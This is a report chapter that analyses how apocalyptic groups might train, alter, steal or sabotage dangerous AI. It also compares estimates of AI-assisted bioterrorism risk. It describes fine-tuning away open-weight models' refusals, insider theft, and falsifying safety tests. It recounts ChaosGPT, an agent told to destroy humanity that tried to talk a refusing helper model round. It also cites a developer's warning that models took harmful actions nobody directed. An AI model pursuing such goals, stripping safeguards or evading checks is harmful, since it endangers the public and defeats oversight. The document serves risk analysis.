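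## Whether such a group could build, steal or release a dangerous AI

An AI that only gives advice leaves the physical work to its user, so the clumsiness of novices in the laboratory trials gives some protection. That clumsiness would not matter if the AI were itself the weapon, but the group would then need an AI that could kill on a huge scale while everyone else tried to stop it. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed even to escape human control.

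If such an AI became possible, a group could train its own, modify one that a developer had published, steal one, or disable the safeguards on a developer's system. Almost nobody can afford to train one. The other routes cost far less and depend mostly on what AI companies publish and whom they employ.

### Training a frontier model

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips and staff the biggest expenses. The estimate counts only the share of the chips' value that a run uses up, since developers keep using the chips afterwards. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, with data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023.

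Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. The run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for a little over three months. It also used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in that time. No sect could hide a project of that size from its chip supplier or electricity company.

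Aum had enough money to pay for the final training run. The sect's $300 million to $1 billion in 1995 would be roughly twice as much in today's money. But the final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 12 per cent of this kind of spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their figures when they went public in January 2026.

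Costs at the frontier have risen a good deal since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. The table shows how long Aum's whole fortune, taken as $600 million to $2 billion in today's money, would have lasted at each company's rate of spending on computing alone.

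| Developer and period | Computing for research, training and similar work | How long Aum's fortune would have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million in a year | 4 to 14 years |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million in a year | 3 to 9 years |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion in a year | 6 weeks to 5 months |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion in six months | 18 days to 2 months |

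Aum could therefore have matched the computing budget of a second-rank developer for years. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip many failed experiments by learning from the leaders what works, although their three cases are too few to confirm it. A sect might do the same, but it would end up with something like the models that MiniMax and Z.ai already publish, which it could download without spending its fortune on development.

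The difference in staff is just as large. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the past twelve months, which implies a staff of at least 5,000. Aum's weapons work depended on a handful of trained scientists, with about a hundred people helping at the sarin factory. The sect would have had only a very small start on an AI workforce, since it ran shops that sold cheap computers and its spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, had studied artificial intelligence at university.

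AI may reduce the number of people a developer needs. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. A sect could use similar models for its own project, but it would still need chips and electricity.

### Altering an open-weight model

Open-weight release makes a dangerous AI easier for such a group to obtain, because somebody else has already paid for the experiments, chips and staff. The group only has to run the model and change how it behaves, which is much easier than making a weak model capable. Further training can remove a model's refusals for a tiny fraction of the original cost, and Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark included two models altered in this way. The same kind of training could give a model a fixed purpose.

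Running the largest models takes expensive equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which describes a report by Mozilla, the files of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it uses 64 or more specialised chips. Denain and Wu assume that an older type of chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At that rate, 64 chips would cost between $0.8 million and $1.7 million a year, and newer ones would cost more. Most individuals could not afford that, but Aum's sarin factory was worth many times as much.

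Someone acting alone would have to use a smaller model. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

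This route needs very few people and hardly any secrecy, because downloading a popular model is ordinary. For now, it would produce an AI willing to try to destroy humanity but unable to succeed. If a developer ever published a model capable of destroying humanity, nobody could recall the copies.

### How long the gap would last

Open-weight models trail closed ones, and the length of the gap depends on what is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a publicly released closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score of a version of Claude released 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

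The gap is wider for hacking. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in its cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two slightly older open-weight models with closed ones. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

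If a closed model proved able to design a pandemic or evade its developer's control, then on these figures anyone with enough chips could probably download a model with a similar ability three to seven months later, and perhaps run one at home within a year. Defenders would have that long to repair software, tighten the screening of gene orders or prepare medicines. The first Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed at the time, were approved about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. AISI has similarly warned that the shrinking lag leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

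A lag in average scores is only a rough guide to the lag in any particular ability, as the difference between general and hacking tests shows. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer could therefore know about a danger before the public did, which would give more warning if the developer disclosed it.

The lag could also change, because it depends on a few companies choosing to publish strong models. They could withhold a dangerous model or leave certain subjects out of its training, but all of them would have to do this, since a single release would give such a group access.

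### Theft and sympathetic insiders

A group that did not want to wait for a comparable open model could try to steal a closed one. If the open model will be free to download in three to seven months, the theft gains the group only that much time, which is short compared with the five years Aum spent working on its weapons. Stealing makes more sense if companies stop publishing models as strong as the stolen one, or if the group's prophet has predicted that the world will end within months.

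Stealing a dangerous AI would take little money, but the group would need very good hackers or an insider, and then at least the same 64 chips to run it. Leading developers design their defences with foreign intelligence agencies in mind, and a sect would struggle to get past them. AI may narrow the difference in skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users, for about $1,000 each.

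A person with legitimate access avoids many of those defences. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. A year later American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working with Chinese firms. Neither case involved an apocalyptic motive, but both show that AI companies can lose valuable files through people they trust. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which may or may not have included theft.

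If one person in a million is willing to destroy civilization, as Bostrom guessed, a company with 5,000 employees has about a one in 200 chance of employing such a person, and far fewer than 5,000 people would have access to the model weights. But AI researchers are not a random sample of the population. Some have thought a great deal about human extinction, many of them because they want to prevent it, and a movement could try to recruit among them.

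Aum was good at attracting scientists, but its most committed members quit jobs where they could have been useful to it and moved into the commune, as Joyu did when he left Japan's space agency. It got its anthrax through a sympathiser who had access to a laboratory. A sect that wants an insider has to let a gifted convert stay at work, out of the leader's sight and among people who think differently.

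In 2000 the Japanese police discovered that companies run by Aum members had written software for about ten government bodies and more than 80 firms, most of which did not know who was doing the work. The companies won this work by being cheap and competent, and it gave members access to the systems of organisations that would never knowingly have hired them. Nobody found that the members had used the software to cause harm.

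### Sabotaging the safety measures

Sabotage requires no chips and almost no money. A single employee might be able to do it, and would need to hide it only from colleagues. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that even removing the safeguards around a superintelligence would take skills unusual among terrorists.

As with any existential spoiler, the damage such a group could do by sabotaging a safety measure depends on whether the danger it guards against is present and whether anyone can repair the measure in time. If a saboteur switched off a filter, colleagues would probably notice and switch it back on. Quietly falsifying the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release would be worse, because the developer might trust the results for months. That would take an insider with a senior role and the patience to keep doing the rest of the job properly.

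Sabotaging a safeguard can have a milder motive than any other route. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that people may wreck a protective measure without wanting the disaster it prevents, as when a radical environmentalist sabotages a project to cool the planet artificially because the project itself harms nature. An AI company's employee might similarly see a model's restrictions as censorship, or the model as a prisoner. A search for people who hate humanity would not find a saboteur of this sort. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person, and he found it a lawyer. Google dismissed him. Lemoine made his case openly and sabotaged nothing, but he shows that an insider can sincerely take a machine's side.

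### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023 an anonymous user posted a video of ChaosGPT, a modified copy of a free program called Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT allowed OpenAI's models to break a goal into steps, search the web, save notes and use other models as helpers. The user gave ChaosGPT five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. The user also let it run without asking permission for each step.

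ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, the hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It saved a note about the bomb and posted about it on Twitter. It also asked a helper model to research deadly weapons, but the helper refused because it was meant to be peaceful. ChaosGPT tried to persuade it, failed, and went back to searching the web. Its posts about eliminating mankind attracted thousands of followers before Twitter suspended the account.

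ChaosGPT failed because it had only a search engine, a notepad and a Twitter account, with no money, equipment or accomplices. It was also bad at planning: it learned that a huge bomb had once existed but could not work out how to get one. The user never came forward, so the motive is unknown, but they posted the plot on YouTube, which makes it look much more like a joke or a demonstration than a serious attempt to end the world.

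Agents have improved greatly since ChaosGPT. METR measures them by the length of task they can finish half the time, counted as the time a human expert would need. GPT-4 managed tasks of a few minutes. Mozilla estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that by September 2026 the best closed models could manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours and open-weight models were about four months behind. Mozilla also found that the task length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months, which is about eightfold growth a year. A new ChaosGPT could run on an open-weight model altered so that its helper agents would not refuse, and OpenAI could not cut it off.

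An AI agent working for such a group would still have to do far more than a day's work. Like Sandberg and Nelson's biological attacker, it would have to complete a chain of steps, and with an even chance at each of twenty steps it would succeed about once in a million tries. Agents can try again, which improves the odds a lot when they can tell that they have failed. Noticing a failure and retrying is easy with a computer program but much harder in a plot against humanity, where a failed step may bring the police. In 2023 Ackerman called a purpose-built malevolent AI highly speculative, and he was right at the time. An agent that does real damage before someone stops it is no longer as speculative. Anthropic has warned investors, Mint reports, that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed".

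### Who would want an AI that nobody controls

Someone who wants everyone dead might accept any sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its purpose. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a superintelligence built only to calculate the last digit of pi could still exterminate people, because it might want unlimited resources and regard humans as a threat or as raw material. An omnicidal person would therefore not need to give an AI the goal of killing people. But they couldn't count on the result, since an uncontrolled AI, unlike a pathogen, might also ignore humanity, govern it or protect it.

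A movement that expects its own members to survive would need an AI that reliably spared them, so it would have to solve the problem of controlling a very powerful AI. A group that had solved that problem could rule the world without destroying it.

This reasoning assumes that believers think about survival in practical terms. Aum taught that karma would protect its members, and a sect with enough faith in such protection might release an AI expecting it to kill only the wicked. Kallenborn and Ackerman also mention groups that accept the loss of all physical life and trust that something immortal will remain. So the motive is weakest in movements that prepare for life after the catastrophe with shelters and a shadow government, and stronger in those that leave survival to supernatural forces.

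### Thinkers who would accept replacement by AI

Some people who wish no one harm think it might be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would in time outgrow their parents. Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes further. It argues that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, with fairly little sacrifice on our part, we ought to bring about our own extinction to make room for them.

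Replacing humans with machines does not require killing anyone. Parents already accept that their children will replace them, and people could make way for machines by having fewer children or none. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991, asks people to make the same choice for the sake of the natural world.

Succession faces serious objections. Most people have not agreed to be succeeded, and a few companies might settle the matter for them. Nobody knows whether machines can have experiences, and if they can't, a world of them would contain no lives in Shiller's sense, let alone better ones. Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. The hardest case among these thinkers is the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a dispute over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people. He still leaned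 towards building them, with misgivings. He did not call for a war, but he was willing to take a risk that most people would find monstrous.

Thinkers who believe that AI should inherit the Earth want worthy successors, so they have a strong reason to oppose the release of whatever half-understood system is available, whereas an omnicidal person doesn't care who comes afterwards. Critch and Tsimerman imagine killers who would combine the two motives by giving AI a "fresh start", but there is no public evidence of anyone acting on that idea. Peaceful believers are more likely to pose a risk through sabotage, because they could remove a restriction on an AI system at work and feel they had done nothing violent.

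### No known attempt

No apocalyptic or omnicidal movement is publicly known to have tried to build, steal or release an AI as a weapon. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers, and soon governments, would know about it, so a secret attempt to train one almost certainly hasn't happened. But a theft might stay hidden, since a company might not notice it or might prefer not to announce it, and sabotage by a careful insider might look like an ordinary mistake.

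The lack of reports is weakest as evidence against attempts with altered open-weight models, because anyone can run one on a private machine and give it the goal that ChaosGPT had. ChaosGPT itself is known only because its maker wanted people to watch. Some people have very probably repeated the experiment for fun, and a few may have meant it. If so, they failed, probably because the models were too weak, an obstacle that is disappearing faster than the others.

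## Counts, forecasts and estimates of the risk

Nobody can count private attempts to turn an AI against humanity, but researchers have spent decades counting people who tried to kill with germs, poisons or radioactive material. Most estimates of the risk AI might add start from those counts.

### The record of attempts

*Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025), from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, describes databases of non-state groups and individuals who sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti's report for the AI policy institute GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), says one Maryland database lists 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, 263 of them successful. Of these attempts, 130 involved biological agents, and 26 of those succeeded. An attempt counts as successful if the agent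 was obtained, whether or not it harmed anyone. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. CTC Sentinel's *Going Viral* calls bioterrorism extremely rare among the more than 200,000 terrorist events on record.

In 1984 the Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru with a commune in Oregon, put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill but killed no one. Al-Qaeda paid a Pakistani microbiologist to find a deadly strain of anthrax and gave the laboratory work to a man whose experience was in routine blood and urine tests. It never obtained a dangerous strain, according to *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018). The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins alone had sent them.

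The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters, a large income and, for a time, the Iraqi city of Mosul, where it could work without interference. It made mustard gas in 2015, but Leitenberg found that it was of poor quality and that nobody reported any deaths from it. Aum, which was also rich, killed people with sarin, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. One expert with access to a government laboratory carried out the deadliest biological attack on this list.

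### Why there have been so few

Biosecurity specialists interviewed for Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gave two main reasons why attackers would avoid biological weapons. They are hard to make, and they work badly as weapons. An attacker cannot time a virus or aim it, and cannot vaccinate his own side without giving the plan away. A bomb or a gun is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it does not obviously make biological weapons more attractive than the alternatives.

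Motive also affects the risk. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, because a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters.

These reasons explain the behaviour of ordinary terrorists better than that of omnicidal people. Someone who wants everybody dead has no side to protect and doesn't need a disease that can be targeted. If such people exist and have not attacked, they must be very few, or lack the skill, equipment or persistence.

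Specialists disagree widely about how many people have the skill and equipment to misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could do it. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many if private companies are included. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but assumed that one in ten had the necessary knowledge, one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough, which left 40 to 70 people. The two disagreed mainly about how difficult one late step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night.

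Nobody has a good count of people who want to kill everyone. Torres published a survey of individual cases in 2018, but Righetti thought only about three of the fifteen resembled the kind of person he was trying to count. He also compared the size of online forums for misanthropes, deep ecologists and believers in the apocalypse with that of larger political communities, and guessed that about 450,000 Americans hold views whose extreme version could justify an epidemic. He then assumed that such people turn to violence about as often as other extremists, or somewhat more often, and that 10 to 50 per cent of those who did would try to cause a pandemic. His middle estimate was one attempt by an American adult every ten years, with a range from about one every seven months to one every 180 years. He acknowledges that forum membership is poor evidence of intent because many members are joking.

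### Earlier forecasts

In June 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, published his survey of security specialists on the chances of various attacks. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) became the best-known forecast of its kind. CBS News reported that its headline result was a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack somewhere in the world within five years.

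That figure came from compounding the specialists' answers about each type of weapon, which the committee's staff had asked about separately, according to Fox News' *Study 50 Percent Chance of WMD Attack*. The specialists also disagreed a good deal. Their average five-year estimate for a nuclear attack was 16.4 per cent, but the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) gives the median as 10 per cent, so a minority of very worried specialists had pulled the average up.

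Later writers used the figures carelessly. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a paper that treated the figures as the odds of an attack on the United States, although the question covered the whole world. According to that paper, the high end of the range would justify spending five times as much on defence as the low end.

The worst attacks that specialists had forecast did not happen. In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to prove correct. Insurgents in Iraq did set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, but the deaths apparently all came from the explosions rather than the chlorine. Whether these bombings count toward the forecasts depends on how large an attack the specialists had in mind.

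A 50 per cent forecast that fails is weak evidence of bad judgement, just as one toss of a coin is weak evidence about the coin. The ten-year averages make a slightly better test. They were 40 per cent for a radiological attack, 32.6 for a biological one, 30.5 for a chemical one and 29.2 for a nuclear one. If the four risks were independent, the chance of a decade with no attack at all was

$$0.600 \times 0.674 \times 0.695 \times 0.708 \approx 0.20$$

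A government carried out a mass killing with sarin during the decade, in Syria in 2013. If only terrorist attacks count, either the specialists were too pessimistic or an outcome with a one-in-five chance occurred. Leitenberg has no doubt that they were too pessimistic. He writes of "supposedly 'informed' persons" and thinks that analysts after 2001 worked amid self-reinforcing alarm. In 2018 he rated the threat from all four kinds of weapon as very low, because an attacker needs both a dangerous organism and competent people, and terrorists had seldom had either.

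Peter Bergen, a journalist who has followed al-Qaeda for decades, agrees about the past. Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, he describes the fear of terrorists with such weapons after 2001 as hype that helped lead the United States into war in Iraq. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology could now lower the barriers that made the fear unrealistic. One of his reasons is that the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies instead of politicians. This is weak evidence that the warnings are sincere, since a company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it. His better evidence is that in August 2026 scientists at Stanford announced 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed. They infect only bacteria, but they show that a program can write a working virus from scratch.

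### Righetti's model

Righetti replaces the single guess of the Lugar survey with six smaller ones. He considers only lone attackers, by whom he means up to five people acting without direction from an organisation or a state. The event he estimates is an epidemic that such people start on purpose and that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He multiplies six quantities:

$$A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D = \text{expected deaths per year}$$

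$A$ is the number of people with enough money to buy the equipment. The estimate uses American figures for degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world. It separates biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, STEM graduates, and everyone else.

$L$, the share who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza in a proper laboratory, depends on how long people keep trying. From records of past plots and a survey of specialists, he estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about 8 per cent would continue for a year and 4 per cent for two. At present, most of the chance that an ordinary science graduate succeeds comes from the few who would keep going for a year or more. An AI adviser would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to help the many who would quit within six months.

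$O$ is the share of people who would succeed at everything outside the laboratory work, such as getting materials, setting up a workplace, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. It is about 65 per cent for the biologists and 26 per cent for the others. The report's summary tables mislabel these figures as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The detailed chapter gives them as success rates, and only that reading fits the head counts, in which 33,000 biologists capable of the laboratory work become 22,000 who could also do the rest.

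$R$ is the share who would try in a given year, meaning they would put in at least a month of serious work. $E$ is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. He puts it at about 20 per cent, based on a 40 per cent chance that any published design could start an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16 per cent. $D$, the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off, is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million based on natural epidemics.

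The table gives the estimates that differ between the three kinds of people. Where AI coaching changes an estimate, the second figure is the value with coaching.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and technology graduates | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus ($L$) | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
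| Would get past the other obstacles ($O$) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Without coaching, the entries give about 20,000 capable biologists and 52,000 capable people in each of the other two columns. Multiplying each number by the rate at which people in that group try, adding the results and taking 20 per cent of the total gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16 per cent. The published figure is 0.15 per cent, or one epidemic in roughly 670 years.

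The other published totals match the entries less closely. The report gives 89,000 capable people where the entries imply 124,000, and 2,000 expected deaths a year where they imply about 4,000. The published totals are medians from 100,000 simulations in which every quantity varies over a wide range, and multiplying the medians of skewed distributions does not give the exact median of the result. The uncertainty is much larger than these gaps, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent for the yearly chance of an epidemic.

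### What AI coaching would change

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a controlled trial shows that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza-like virus within three months. In the second, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The Active Site trial found no such gain with mid-2025 models, so Righetti's forecast is about better models.

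With both kinds of coaching and no new safeguards, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the newcomers are less inclined to try than the biologists. Even so, on the figures in the table, the biologists' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters without coaching to about a fifth with it.

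Part of the increase comes from his assumption that twice as many non-specialists would try once they knew that AI improved their chances. If AI coaching did not change how many tried, then by the same arithmetic the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1. In a further scenario, AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly chance only slightly, to 1.3 per cent, but an epidemic would be far deadlier, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

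Eleven reviewers checked the estimates: six specialists, including Gary Ackerman, co-author of *Existential Terrorism*, and five forecasters with outstanding records. Their median answers were 0.1 per cent a year without coaching and 0.6 per cent with it. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read a draft of the reasoning and knew Righetti's answer. They also disagreed widely with one another, and some of their ranges did not overlap at all.

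### Where the omnicidal come in

The model includes people who want the end of the world through $R$, one of its least certain quantities. Righetti's best guess for science graduates is 0.03 per million a year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. He based it on several rough comparisons, including the Maryland database, which has 13 relevant cases of people seeking biological agents in about thirty years, and the rate at which Americans have plotted to kill a president, of which he found 32 known cases since the Second World War. He gave less weight to a survey in which a few answers implied that one person in a thousand would try, a rate he thought absurd.

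Public records probably miss many attempts. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, but some specialists have said that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

Bostrom's guess that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual is far higher than any rate in the table. Read as a yearly rate and applied to every capable person, it would raise the chance of an epidemic to about 2.5 per cent without AI coaching and about 20 per cent with it. Skill and intent reinforce each other. Righetti found that raising only the graduates' skill to 10 per cent, or only their intent to one in a million, kept expected deaths below about 33,000 a year, while raising both pushed them above 100,000.

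$R$ includes people who want 10,000 deaths for revenge or fame, so most of the people it counts may not be omnicidal. Omnicidal people are rarer, but they would probably be more willing to spend years on the project and would have fewer reasons to choose another weapon. The model assumes that everyone gives up at the same rate, so it may underestimate the danger from each omnicidal person. It does not estimate how many omnicidal people there are.

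The model does not cover movements. Righetti excludes Aum because more than five of its members worked on weapons. He concentrates on novices partly because several expert reviews concluded that better-equipped groups may already be able to make a dangerous virus. If so, AI adds less to what those groups can do. But Aum could not find out why its germs were harmless, which suggests that AI could add more.

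Rose Hadshar, a researcher who built a database of past cases for the study, found one group between 1970 and 2024, Aum, that she thought would very likely have sought a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible. She listed six more as possible, including R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. One clear case in 55 years is about 1.8 per cent a year. If such a group had a 20 per cent chance of making and releasing a virus, and the virus had a 20 per cent chance of spreading widely, the yearly risk would be about 0.07 per cent, half of what Righetti estimates for lone attackers. If AI raised the group's chance of making and releasing the virus to 50 per cent, the risk would be about 0.18 per cent. The chances of success are invented, but the calculation shows that leaving out groups could matter as much as many of the details within the model.

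Terrorist groups tend to be caught sooner than lone attackers. In an American study that Righetti cites, an average of 370 days passed between a group's first preparations and its members' arrest, compared with 1,900 days for lone attackers.

### Other estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 expert forecasters a similar question. As Righetti reads the results, their median estimate of the yearly risk was about 0.3 per cent, rising to about 2 per cent if AI reached a comparable level. Those figures are roughly double his own, and he suspects that laboratory accidents, which he left out, explain part of the difference.

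Estimates of extinction are much lower, and experts disagree about them more. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the chance that engineered pathogens would wipe out humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 0.01 per cent among the expert forecasters and 1 per cent among specialists in biological risk, though only seven of the specialists completed the final survey. Despite debate, the two groups moved further apart during the tournament, as the forecasters lowered their estimates about tenfold and the specialists raised theirs slightly.

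The economics writer Noah Smith gave the most alarming numbers on his blog Noahpinion. He imagines a rejected 16-year-old in 2029 who asks an AI model without safeguards to end the human race, and the model arranges everything through commercial laboratories. "Off the top of my head", he puts the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation at about 10 per cent, and the chance of "truly world-changing levels of destruction" at about 30 per cent. He gives no time frame or calculation for either figure.

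| Estimate | What would happen | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | A lone attacker causes an epidemic that kills over 10,000 | One year | 0.15%, or about 1% with AI coaching |
| His reviewers | The same | One year | 0.1%, or 0.6% with AI coaching |
| Forecasting Research Institute | People cause an epidemic, on purpose or by accident | One year | About 0.3%, or about 2% with capable AI |
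| Expert forecasters in the 2022 tournament | Engineered pathogens cause human extinction | To 2100 | 0.01% |
| Biological risk specialists in the tournament | The same | To 2100 | 1% |
| Noahpinion | AI-enabled bioterrorism ends civilisation | No date | About 10% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the periods and events that the estimates cover. A constant yearly risk of 0.15 per cent would give a chance of about 10 per cent of at least one such epidemic by 2100. Smith's estimate is also 10 per cent, but for an event that would kill billions, while the epidemic might kill 10,000 people. Righetti treats 10 million deaths as near the top of the range, or 100 million in the scenario with more dangerous viruses, so his model does not estimate the chance of extinction. Smith's 10 per cent and the forecasters' 0.01 per cent do conflict, unless almost every collapse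 of civilisation would leave survivors.

### Can past attacks predict future ones?

Biological terrorism killed nine people in fifty years, or about 0.18 a year. Righetti's baseline estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year, about 11,000 times as many. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from an event that has never happened, so anyone who judges the risk by the historical record will find the estimate absurd.

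But the record is too short to settle the question. If the chance of an epidemic had been 0.15 per cent a year throughout those fifty years, the chance of seeing none would have been $0.9985^{50}$, or 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would still have been about 60 per cent. Only a risk of around 5 per cent a year becomes hard to believe, because the chance of seeing no epidemic would then have been about 8 per cent. So the absence of a catastrophe is good evidence against the highest estimates of past risk, but it gives almost no help in telling a yearly risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

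People who worry about engineered pandemics add that future attackers may differ from past terrorists. Past terrorists used violence to send a message, and the record shows what people with that aim choose. Someone who thinks the planet would be better without humans, or that ending all suffering justifies ending all life, has no use for a small attack. Such people would appear in the record only once they believed they could kill nearly everyone.

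The argument explains why evidence of such people is missing, but the evidence would also be missing if no such people existed. Bartkus, the nearest known case, did the opposite of what the argument predicts by choosing a small, symbolic target. Sceptics also doubt that a careful environmentalist would plan a pandemic for nature's sake, since that person would have to worry about the disease mutating and spreading to other species.

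The sceptics mainly object to the jump from killing many people to killing everyone. A disease that killed nearly all of humanity would have to be extremely deadly, keep spreading as people hid from one another, reach isolated communities and overcome every medicine. Killing 95 per cent of people is much harder than killing 5 per cent, and killing the rest is harder again. The sceptics also doubt that anyone, however intelligent, could design such a disease without large-scale experiments, which would again require staff, money and secrecy. They think a government or a big laboratory is more likely than a small band of fanatics to kill millions, by accident or on purpose.

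Smith answers that nature is a poor guide to what people can build, and that Old World diseases killed perhaps 90 per cent of the population of the Americas. That catastrophe involved several diseases, conquest and more than a century, so it is better evidence that enormous losses are possible than that sudden ones are. His stronger argument, which Amodei also makes, is that a vaccine could not reach people fast enough even if AI designed it within hours.

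Past attempts are the best available evidence of how many people will try, because motives usually change more slowly than technology. But they are a poor guide to how many will succeed, since most of those who failed lacked skills that AI may supply. Leitenberg's two requirements, a dangerous organism and competent people, explain past outcomes well, and AI mainly affects the second.

Specialists are reluctant to publicly discuss the remaining question, whether anybody could now design a pathogen that spreads well enough. Righetti withheld some of his reasoning on it for fear of helping an attacker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, answers on whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists fell into two clusters, with many respondents confident that one does and many confident that none does.
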